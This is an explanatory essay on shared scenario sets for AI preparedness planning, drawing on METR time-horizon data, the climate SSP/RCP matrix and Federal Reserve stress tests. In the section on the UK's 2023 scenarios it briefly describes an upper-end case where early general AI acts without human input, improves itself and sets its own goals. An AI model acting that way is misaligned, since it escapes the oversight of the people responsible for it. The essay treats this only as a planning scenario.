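# Shared scenario sets for AI capability and preparedness planning

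## What a shared scenario set is and what problem it addresses

A shared scenario set is a small, fixed group of descriptions of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop, which several organisations agree to use in their planning. Each description specifies details such as what AI systems can do by a given year and who can use them. Companies, ministries and agencies test their own plans against the same descriptions and can then compare the results. Climate researchers, bank supervisors and defence planners have long worked this way.

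The practice is new for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British departments five scenarios as a common baseline. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios. It is a working paper written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and does not represent the OECD's official views.

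### Two plans for "advanced AI by 2030"

Suppose a developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) and a health ministry each publish a plan called "Ready for advanced AI by 2030".

| | The developer's plan | The ministry's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What "advanced AI" can do | Finish software projects that take an engineer a month, including finding and exploiting security holes | Do the desk work of a competent official, such as drafting letters and sorting referrals |
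| When it arrives | January 2028 | December 2030 |
| Who can use it | Staff and fifty vetted customers for a year, then the public, with safeguards | Anybody who downloads a free copy |
| What the organisation will do | Test the safeguards during 2028, release in January 2029 | Replace old hospital software between January 2029 and December 2030 |

Each plan is sensible on its own, but by the developer's calendar, the public gets a system skilled at breaking into computers in the same month that the ministry's contractors start work, and some hospitals would run on weak software for two more years. The developer counts on safeguards to stop customers from attacking hospitals, so this may do no harm. The ministry expects free copies, from which a criminal could remove any safeguard, but expects them to be good at letters and not at hacking. Neither organisation has considered a free copy of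 something like the developer's system circulating in 2029. An official who reads both documents cannot tell whether the plans fit together, and more detail in either would not help, because the two organisations are preparing for different futures.

With a shared scenario, both would have to say what they will have in place if, in January 2029, anybody can download a system that breaks into old hospital software. They can do this without first agreeing on whether the scenario is likely.

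### The basic terms

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. "Internally consistent" means that all the parts could occur together. If AI can do most office work but hardly any firm uses it, the scenario has to include a reason, such as a legal ban or a very high price.

A parameter is a factor that the set fixes at a stated value in each scenario. The invented plans differ on three of them: ability, date and access. Give each of the three two possible values and the result is a scenario matrix with eight cells, a grid whose axes are the parameters and whose cells are possible scenarios. Nobody wants to test a plan eight times over, and with more parameters the number soon becomes absurd, so the authors of a set pick out a few cells and write those up. (The Government Office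 for Science calls its parameters "critical uncertainties" and has six.)

In a preparedness plan, an organisation states what it will do if AI reaches some level of ability, who will do it and by when. The plan's triggers and lead times are especially important. A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a planned action. Lead time is the time between deciding to act and having the measure in place, which is two years for the ministry's hospital software.

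Scenarios differ from forecasts, which say what will happen or how probable it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. But thezvi also offers a good reason for planners to want more than a forecast. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the decisive events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Even someone with firm views on dates therefore needs at least two scenarios.

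In a stress test, planners run a plan through every scenario in the set to see where it fails. A tabletop exercise is narrower because it covers a single incident. The people who would handle the emergency meet for a few hours while a facilitator gives them news of the incident as it unfolds, and they say what they would do at each step. This works well for discovering that the duty officer has an outdated phone number, but poorly for discovering that a two-year procurement began a year late.

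A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a developer's own safety policy, at which the developer commits to further measures such as tighter security. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already. Such a threshold is more like a trigger than a scenario. It concerns one company's models, so a hospital manager can't use it to judge when criminals will have the same ability.

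### Who plans, and for what

Developers plan how to release their models, what safeguards to put on them and how to protect them from theft, and their decisions can take effect within weeks. Ministries plan budgets, training, procurement and legislation, which have lead times of years. AI now affects nearly every ministry. In Britain, for example, thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the Government Office for Science's workshops.

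Emergency and cyber agencies worry instead about how many incidents they can handle at once. Specialists can help one hospital that loses its computers, but there may not be enough of them to help forty on the same day. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have to build tests for models that haven't arrived yet. International bodies mostly plan for shared assessments and common rules. The OECD paper, for example, fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's own summary.

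These plans depend on one another. The cyber agency's staffing depends on what developers release and to whom, and the safety institute can warn a ministry only about abilities it knows how to measure.

### Time horizon and doubling time

Ability is the hardest of the example's three parameters to state, because "advanced" has no unit. One measure the Government Office for Science draws on is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

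In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It has the AI model attempt each task, normally six times, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took a human. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which it reaches 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

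A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reading of METR's data file from October 2026. Which figure a planner should use depends on who is harmed when the model fails. A criminal who fails to break into a hospital can often try again, so the cyber agency should use the longer horizon. A hospital that hands work to an AI system without checking it needs the shorter one, and even that allows one failure in five. METR publishes no figure for 99%, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

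The horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, though people often misread it as how long a system can run by itself. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, not an employee who has worked on it for years.

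The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months for the period since 2019. METR (2026) used a newer set of tasks, counted only models since 2023, and estimated 131 days, or a little over four months.

The month-long software project in the invented developer's plan shows how much the difference matters. A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double 3.8 times, which would take until May 2027 if each doubling takes four months and until the spring of 2028 if each takes seven. METR finds that the trend at 80% success is very similar, so the same doubling times can be used there. Requiring 80% success lowers the starting point to 70 minutes and raises the number of doublings to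 7.2, which gives the summer of 2028 at the faster pace and the spring of 2030 at the slower. These dates are not forecasts, but they show that four planners could all write "the trend continues" and be preparing for the same ability almost three years apart.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

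In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth of recent years may come from models moving through this easier range, which is a reason to include more than one doubling time in a scenario set.

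### Where measured ability stands in late 2026

METR's older tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and the best models have reached that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. None of the evaluations that AI models designed were useful to METR's staff, but the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

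AI models do worse on real work than on test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. On METR's test tasks, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 already had even odds of completing 12-hour tasks in February. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's capability index. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra only on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

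In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His case on the first point is strong, but OpenAI's figures are less reassuring about the pace of progress than he suggests, because they show a success rate doubling in seven months.

Public measurements also lag behind what developers have internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),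 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A scenario that sets AI ability at "a 12-hour time horizon" is incomplete unless it also specifies the success rate, the kind of task, and whether the figure refers to the best public model or the best model anywhere.

### Three degrees of sharing

Organisations can share a great deal of this apparatus or very little, and what they can compare afterwards depends on how much.

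In the closest form of sharing, organizations use the same scenarios, with every parameter set to the same value. If a ministry's plan fails in one scenario, anyone can look up what a developer would be doing in that scenario. The Government Office for Science intends this kind of sharing when it asks departments to treat its scenario set as a shared baseline.

In a looser arrangement, organisations share the same parameters but each chooses its own values. The developer might plan for AI that can complete month-long software projects in 2028, and the ministry for the same ability in 2030. Their results are no longer directly comparable, but a reader can see how much the assumptions differ and can ask the ministry to rerun its plan with the earlier date.

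Britain's Department of Health and Social Care did something close to this with the Government Office for Science's framework. It took high AI capability as given, picked the three scenarios that fitted, and reinterpreted the remaining parameters for health and care. Besides changing values, it changed what "access" means. In the original set, the term covers how concentrated the development of leading models is and who can afford to use them, but in the department's version it covers the infrastructure and skills to deploy AI at scale. Two teams using these different definitions could both report "high access", but their results would not be comparable.

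The weakest form is a shared vocabulary alone, and examples are easy to find. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The OECD paper has four, from stalled to accelerated progress. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a foresight team in the Cabinet Office sketches three more for government analysts. All three publications describe "scenarios", but a plan could pass the fastest scenario in each without anybody knowing whether it had passed the same test three times or three different tests. The word "timelines" causes the same problem, as thezvi points out, because people use it for the time until quite different milestones. The invented developer and ministry also shared only the phrase "advanced AI by 2030", with no parameter to define it.

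## How a standard matrix makes separate plans comparable

People who compare two preparedness plans usually see the quality of each plan mixed with how favourable its assumptions are. A scenario matrix lets them separate the two.

Suppose the health ministries of two invented countries, Northland and Southland, are both replacing old hospital software. Each publishes how many months its hospitals will keep running the old software after anybody can download an AI system that breaks into it. Northland will finish in December 2030 and assumes that the AI system arrives in January 2031, so its figure is 0. Southland will finish in June 2030 but assumes January 2029, so its figure is 18. Northland looks better prepared only because it assumes a later date. If both plans used both dates, the January 2031 figure would be 0 for each country, and the January 2029 figure would be 24 for Northland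 and 18 for Southland.

| Free system arrives | Northland's exposure | Southland's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 24 months | 18 months |
| January 2031 | 0 months | 0 months |

Southland's plan is better if the system arrives early and no worse if it arrives late. The published gap of 18 months has two parts:

Published gap = (Southland 2029 − Northland 2029) + (Northland 2029 − Northland 2031)

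18 = (18 − 24) + (24 − 0) = −6 + 24

The first bracket compares the two plans under the same assumption, and the second shows how much changing the assumption affects one plan. Southland's faster work reduces the gap by 6 months, while Northland's optimistic date adds 24 months. If both ministries use the same date, the second bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from the plans.

Planners also need to watch how the scenarios in a set differ. Suppose the second scenario delayed the free system to 2031 and also restricted it to vetted customers. Northland's exposure would drop to zero, but nobody could tell which change was responsible. Controlled variation avoids this problem by changing one parameter while holding the others fixed. It can still mislead planners if they hold the others at only one value. If only vetted customers ever get the system, and none of them attacks hospitals,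 exposure is zero whether the system arrives in 2029 or 2031. A planner who tested only that case would conclude that the date doesn't matter. Planners therefore use a grid instead of a list, so that they vary the date under both kinds of access.

Both ministries must also report the same output and calculate it the same way. A common date would not help if Northland counted months and Southland counted hospitals. Even if both counted months, they would need to agree whether exposure ends when the contractor delivers the new software or when the last hospital switches over.

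### The climate matrix

Climate researchers have applied this logic on a much larger scale. The damage from climate change depends on how much the planet warms, but also on how many people there are, how rich they are and how well their governments work. In *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) put warming and these social conditions on separate axes.

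One axis is "forcing", meaning how far human activity has shifted the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are four paths for the gases and particles that cause this shift. Each is named after its approximate forcing in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. The lowest is consistent with limiting warming to 2°C.

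The other axis has five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how societies could develop. In *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) explain that teams of experts wrote a narrative for each pathway, turned it into tables of assumptions, and then added projections of population, economic growth and urbanisation. The pathways differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt.

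| Pathway | Kind of society | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4 | High inequality | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier |

The RCPs and SSPs are both deliberately incomplete. An RCP does not specify what kind of society produced the emissions, and an SSP leaves out climate damage and policies against climate change. Climate modellers could therefore start working with the RCPs, which came out in 2011, years before the final SSPs in 2017. A researcher studying heat deaths can combine the population of SSP3 with the climate of RCP4.5, then change one while holding the other fixed.

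Researchers have used the matrix to compare the effects of warming and social conditions. In one analysis, global exposure to combined water, energy and land risks roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again at 3°C. Social conditions mattered at least as much as warming for people vulnerable to poverty, whose exposure was 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3 than in SSP1.

### Why the baselines leave out climate policy

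To measure a policy's effect, a researcher needs a baseline scenario without that policy. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, use the SSPs as this baseline. If an SSP already included a carbon tax, comparing a policy scenario with it would hide part of the tax's effect.

Kriegler and colleagues include a measure in a baseline if a government would adopt it even with no concern about the climate. A renewable energy quota adopted for energy security belongs in the SSP, but a later tightening of the quota to cut emissions does not. They admit that this test is hard to apply when a government has several motives. Another difficulty is that some climate policy already exists. Europe has a carbon market, so a European baseline without one is wrong from the first year. To address this, they suggest a minimal package of existing policies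 that researchers can add back.

In the results of Riahi and colleagues, the SSP baselines, which add no climate policy, end the century with forcing of between about 5.0 and 8.7 watts per square metre. Every cell below that range needs a climate policy, and many different policies could lead to the same cell.

Kriegler and colleagues therefore add a third element, shared climate policy assumptions, which cover the goals of policy, the measures governments use and the obstacles they meet. When researchers want a separate third axis, they leave out the emissions goal, since the forcing level already fixes it. The remaining assumptions include whether countries act together, when each region joins and whether policy covers farming and forestry. Without shared assumptions, two teams could use the same SSP and forcing level but produce cost estimates that aren't comparable, because one assumed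 a global carbon market and the other assumed a mix of national schemes.

The same rule would help people who write AI scenarios. A government that wants to know what a licensing law for advanced models would achieve has to start from a scenario without the law. If the scenario already includes the law's effects, the government will either miss the benefit or count it twice.

### Empty cells, and how much depends on the model

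Some cells of the climate matrix are empty. Riahi and colleagues used six integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and emissions. No model run with a target of 2.6 watts per square metre could reach it from SSP3. SSP3 is a poor and divided world. Its richer regions join global climate action between 2020 and 2040 and its poorer ones between 2030 and 2050, which leaves too little time to reach the target. Only one model failed to reach 2.6 from SSP5. Only the SSP5 baseline reaches 8.5, the top of the range.

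Other combinations fail before anybody runs a model. A world of hostile regional blocs cannot also have a single global carbon market.

An empty cell of the first sort does not prove that the future is impossible. The model may have run out of ways to cut emissions, reached its built-in limit on how fast a technology spreads, or needed a carbon price so high that its equations no longer had a solution. Modelling teams also define "infeasible" differently. Conversely, a model may easily fill a cell that describes a politically unachievable future.

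Empty cells can also leave users without the scenario they need. The most extreme warming occurs only with SSP5, which describes a rich society that adapts well, so anyone studying extreme warming in a vulnerable society has no consistent combination to use. Riahi and colleagues suggest filling this gap with a variant of SSP3 that has faster economic growth.

Two filled cells can differ partly because different models produced them. The average carbon price over the century (discounted to present value) needed to reach 2.6 watts per square metre is about $9 per tonne of carbon dioxide in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5. These are "marker" figures, for which the researchers chose one representative model per pathway, and they chose different models for these two. The policy assumptions also differ, because the researchers picked them to reinforce the difficulties in each narrative. The price difference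 therefore can't be attributed to the two societies alone.

For SSP2 alone, with the same target and the same broad policy assumptions, the price ranges from $10 to $110 depending on the model. To deal with this, Riahi and colleagues run several pathways through one model to show the effect of the assumptions, and one pathway through several models to show the effect of the models and of how each team interprets the narrative.

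### What researchers did with the framework

In 2020, climate researchers who had helped build the framework reviewed how others were using it. They counted more than 1,370 analyses that used the SSPs and over 700 studies that combined them with RCPs. More than half of the SSP studies dealt with impacts, adaptation and vulnerability. Over 890 papers used the population figures, over 780 used the economic figures, and about 580 used the narratives. An AI scenario set with only narratives would lack the kind of numerical data these researchers used most often.

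The framework also gave large scientific assessments, including three special reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a common basis. But its use was uneven. The most common choices were the middle-of-the-road SSP2, at 30%, and the highest forcing level, at 29%, whose plausibility is now disputed.

The reviewers found several weaknesses. Many studies combined societies and forcing levels that the models had been unable to reconcile. There was no agreed way to adapt the global pathways to a region or city, which led to many local versions that were hard to compare. Participants in local planning often found a world without climate policy unrealistic. Some of the figures started from 2010 and were out of date. The set also made little allowance for sudden disruption, such as violent conflict or unexpectedly fast progress in AI.

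In *A Framework for Multisector Scenarios of Outcomes for Well-Being and Resilience*, O'Neill, Morris and colleagues later identified a more basic problem, which is that the SSP framework coordinates what researchers put into their models but not what they report. One team might publish crop yields, another household spending on food and a third the number of malnourished people. Even if all three used SSP3 correctly, a reader could not combine their results to learn how hungry that world would be.

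### The Federal Reserve's stress test

American bank supervisors avoid this problem by doing the calculations themselves. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession and keep lending. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* contain a baseline and a "severely adverse" scenario, each with quarterly values for 28 variables. Sixteen describe the United States, including unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The other twelve are growth, inflation and the exchange rate for each of four foreign economies or country groups.

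In the severe scenario, unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, and share prices fall about 58%. The Federal Reserve stresses that the scenario is not a forecast. It published a draft for comment beforehand, and the values are public.

The 32 banks in the test supply data on their finances and risks, mostly through their regular reports to regulators. The supervisor runs the test by feeding these data and the scenario into its own models (Federal Reserve, 2026, background notes). The models produce the same measures for every bank: losses, revenues, expenses and capital ratios. A capital ratio compares the bank's own funds, which absorb losses, with the size and riskiness of its assets.

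Because the scenario, the models and the outputs are the same, a difference between two banks' results comes mostly from the banks themselves. The supervisor deliberately makes one exception by adding shocks for some banks. Eight banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and ten face the default of their largest trading partner. Any comparison between Goldman Sachs, which faces both, and Ally Financial, which faces neither, needs to account for this.

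Comparing one year with the next is harder, because the banks and the scenario both change. Federal Reserve (2026) reports that in the 2026 test the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, well above the minimum of 4.5%, after losses of nearly $708 billion. The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years, but the difference doesn't measure how much safer the banks had become. The test covered 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026. The scenario's fall in commercial property prices grew from 30% to 39%, while its fall in economic output shrank from 7.8% to 4.6%. The banks' loans had also grown by about 10%. The supervisor kept its models largely unchanged, which removes one possible explanation for the smaller fall.

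The two systems share a method but differ in almost everything else.

| | Climate matrix | Federal Reserve stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Any research team that wants to use it | 32 large banks, which have to take part |
| Fixed inputs | Societies, forcing levels, policy assumptions | 28 economic variables, plus extra shocks for some banks |
| Who runs the model | Each team runs its own | The supervisor |
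| Outputs | Whatever the team studies | The same measures for every bank |
| Main use | Scientific assessment | Helping to set capital requirements |

Climate researchers struggle to combine their results, but everybody can see from the range of $10 to $110 how uncertain the models are. Each bank gets one figure from one set of models, which makes comparison easy but means that an error in the models affects every bank at once.

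### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI planners already have shared inputs, at least in outline. Any organisation can use the Government Office for Science scenarios, much as any climate team can use SSP3. Ministries could also agree to report the same outputs, which would require negotiation but no new science.

AI scenario sets have no equivalent of the bank supervisor. The Government Office for Science can offer its set to British departments, but it cannot make a foreign ministry or an American developer run the scenarios and share the results. They also lack the data. Banks must report their risks to the Federal Reserve, whereas AI developers largely choose what to disclose, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. For now, an AI set can copy the climate arrangement, in which volunteers use shared inputs, and add common outputs where the volunteers agree to them.

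The hardest condition to meet is an agreed model. A bank supervisor can use past recessions to estimate how many borrowers stop paying when unemployment rises. Climate modellers disagree widely about costs, but they share the physics that links emissions to warming. No agreed model links AI capability to harm. Suppose two analysts both accept a scenario in which anybody can download a system that breaks into old hospital software. One thinks criminals lack technical skill, and so expects ten times as many attacks. The other thinks the main obstacle for criminals is collecting ransoms without getting caught, and expects hardly any increase. Their estimates of harm would differ by a factor of about ten for the same scenario.

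Planners can work around this in two ways. They can compare readiness instead of harm, as Northland and Southland did. The months of exposure depend only on when the system arrives and when the work ends, so the analysts can agree on them even if they disagree about the criminals. Planners can also write the harm into the scenario, stating that forty hospitals lose their computers on the same day. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it sets unemployment at 10% in a scenario without first explaining what would cause it. A cyber agency can use the hospital scenario to test whether it has enough specialists, though it will not learn what level of AI ability would lead to such a day.

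AI also differs from banking in that a leading developer helps decide who can use advanced AI, whereas no single bank decides how high unemployment goes. If a scenario has free copies in January 2029, a developer that plans to keep its models behind safeguards may object that its plan prevents the scenario. Scenario writers can borrow from the climate framework by stating what everybody else does, including rival developers who release free copies, and leaving the developer's own decisions out of the baseline. The developer's plan can then be tested against the scenario, as a carbon tax is in the climate framework.

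### The danger of a common blind spot

Critics can fairly object that a shared set makes everybody overlook the same things. When organisations write their own scenarios, one may think of a danger that the others have missed. If they all use the same five scenarios and none includes that danger, they may all be unprepared for it at once.

The climate framework is an example. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) describes a commentary in which researchers from the Mistra Geopolitics programme call for better treatment of AI and other emerging technologies in the SSPs. Until someone revises the pathways, every study that takes its assumptions from them will have the same gap.

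Bank stress tests have a similar weakness. Interest rates fall in the severe scenarios of both 2025 and 2026, with the three-month rate ending at 0.1% each time. Falling rates raise the value of banks' existing bonds, and for certain large banks the Federal Reserve counts those gains towards capital. A bank whose real weakness is a sharp rise in rates would therefore see gains in the test when it should be looking for losses. The models used in the tests may also share faults. The Federal Reserve has kept existing capital requirements until 2027 while it considers comments on the models. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) quotes its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, on the chance to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models".

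Publishing the scenarios is a partial defence because it lets outsiders criticise the assumptions, though few may do so. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, the draft scenarios attracted five comments. A shared set may also reduce variety less than it appears to, since planners who work separately often read the same forecasts and the same METR chart, and may produce similar scenarios anyway.

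A better answer is for each organisation to run the shared set and then add its own scenarios. The extra shocks for trading banks follow this principle, since every bank runs a common core and some also run additions that test their particular vulnerabilities. A health ministry might add a scenario in which its main software supplier goes bankrupt halfway through the work. A developer might add one that draws on test results it cannot publish. Readers cannot compare these extra results across organisations, but they can still compare the shared results if each organisation reports them separately.

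Planners can also run a reverse stress test, in which they describe a failure and then look for the conditions that would produce it. O'Neill and colleagues propose a version of this for climate research. A team runs a model many times under different assumptions, picks out the runs that end in an outcome such as widespread hunger, and uses a classification algorithm to find what those runs have in common. The scenarios are then based on outcomes people care about rather than on prior assumptions about which inputs matter.

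Without a model that links capability to harm, AI planners have to do most of this by hand, but even simple arithmetic is useful. Suppose Northland decides that more than 12 months of exposure would be a failure. Its work ends in December 2030, so the plan fails if the free system arrives before January 2030. If the contractor is six months late, the plan fails if the system arrives before July 2030. Northland now has a date to watch for that appears in neither of its two scenarios. When its officials ask what could make the contractor late, they may discover that Southland has hired the same firm, which they would not have found by varying assumptions about AI.

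Such a test depends on the imagination of the people who run it, and they may have some of the same blind spots as the people who wrote the shared set. Its results also apply to only one plan, so Northland and Southland cannot use them to rank themselves. But if several ministries trace their failures to the same overworked contractor, that is a good reason to add the contractor to the shared set.

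## Choosing the parameters and reducing the matrix to a few scenarios

Adding the overworked contractor to the shared set as a parameter would double the number of possible scenarios, because every existing combination could occur with the contractor on time or late. Five yes-or-no parameters give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. The people building a set therefore have to be strict about what they accept as a parameter, and even then they must discard nearly all the combinations.

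### What makes a good parameter

A parameter in a shared set should affect the decisions of several users. How quickly AI improves, for example, matters to developers, ministries and cyber agencies. But if only Northland and Southland depend on the contractor, they can include it in their own scenarios.

A parameter should also be uncertain. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the forerunner of the 2026 set, treats some developments, such as further improvement in the best models, as nearly certain and makes them the background to every scenario. A parameter can also stop being uncertain before the scenarios are published. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that published *The future of AI*, began work on its scenarios in August 2024. Its candidate parameters included that November's US presidential election, which was decided before the scenarios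 came out in 2025.

People can agree on which scenario they are in only if they can observe the value of each parameter. The Centre for Future Generations defines each of its parameters. A developer is a "clear front-runner" if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. Outsiders would struggle to measure either while developers keep their best models to themselves, but they would know what to measure. The Government Office for Science gives only verbal descriptions of the two ends of each axis. At the bottom of its security axis, malfunctions and malicious use are "severe and widespread", and at the top they are less frequent and less severe. It does not define the scores in between, so two careful readers could score the same year differently.

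Parameters should be things the users don't control, because anything they control belongs in their plan. This rule is awkward to apply to a shared set, because one organisation can control something that another has to plan around. For example, the health ministry partly decides how much hospitals rely on AI, but the cyber agency has to take it as given.

Finally, each parameter should be distinct from the others. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidates and kept nine. It dropped factors that act mainly through other parameters. A global recession, for example, matters because it deprives developers of money. It also dropped job losses, the number of people who use AI, and other factors that mainly result from other parameters.

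The Government Office for Science keeps both as axes, under the names "labour displacement" and "adoption". Two of its scenarios suggest that job losses depend on more than what AI can do. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's job. In one, unemployment stays stable because law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In the other, AI raises unemployment to recession levels. If law and custom explain the difference, they would be a better parameter than job losses, which planners could then treat as a result.

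### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The Government Office for Science developed the first UK set in 2023. It identified 27 uncertainties through desk research and expert workshops, then grouped them into five broader ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It wrote two extreme outcomes for each of the five. At the lower end of capability, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight. At the upper end, an early form of general AI acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. The office admits that limiting each uncertainty to two extremes is unrealistic, but doing so kept the matrix to 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

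It thinned these out using general morphological analysis, in which planners list every combination of values and strike out any that contains two values that could not occur together. They judge only two values at a time, which is easier than judging a whole scenario.

A small grid shows how it works. Suppose a planner has three yes-or-no parameters: whether AI has automated AI research, whether the American and Chinese governments are racing each other to build the most powerful AI, and whether anybody can download the best models. The planner decides that two pairs are inconsistent:

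- A race without automated research. The Centre for Future Generations rules this out because AI would probably not become a national security priority without very rapid progress.
- A race in which anybody can download the best models. The planner reasons that governments in a race would not hand their best models to their rivals.

| | Automated research | Race | Best models free to download | Result |
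|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Keep |
| B | No | No | Yes | Keep |
| C | No | Yes | No | Strike out: race without automated research |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Strike out for both reasons |
| E | Yes | No | No | Keep |
| F | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| G | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| H | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike out: race with free models |

Two inconsistent pairs remove three of the eight combinations. Judging pairs instead of whole combinations saves little work on a small grid. The 32 combinations of 2023, for instance, contain 40 different pairs. It saves much more on a large one where, for example, six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

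The result depends on the planner's judgements about pairs, and neither of the pairs the planner struck out is logically impossible. A government that is losing the race might publish its models to undercut the leader. One of the UK scenarios for 2030 comes close to a race without automated research. In it, AI progress has slowed and AI research is not fully automated, yet the world has split into American and Chinese blocs that fight each other with cyberattacks. If the planner accepts that this could happen, combination C must be restored. Authors should therefore publish the pairs they strike out, as the Centre for Future Generations did with several, so that users can restore any they consider possible.

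Authors can also strike out combinations for reasons that have nothing to do with consistency. The Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that powerful models could be free to download without large-scale misuse. It left this combination out anyway, because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. That is a reasonable way to save space, but a ministry that hopes to run its services on free models needs to know what happens if things go well too. (One of the published endings, in which free models spread and the defences of large organisations hold, does come close.)

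The Government Office for Science had 13 combinations left after its consistency checks. It used an expert vote to help choose five that it considered diverse and interesting. Nobody considered whether users could compare the scenarios and trace a difference in results to its cause, either for these five or for the set that replaced them.

### The 2026 set and its scores

The 2026 set has six axes, because the Government Office for Science now separates how widely people use AI from what AI does to their jobs. Each axis runs from 1 to 5 and covers the outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI is substantially better than in 2026, and even a 1 for adoption means widespread use. A high score can describe a bad outcome, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers.

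In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and existing designs reach their limits. Organisations give AI little autonomy, and defenders mostly keep pace with attackers. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but there the cause is international conflict, which disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, nearly match the best private ones, and attackers outpace defenders.

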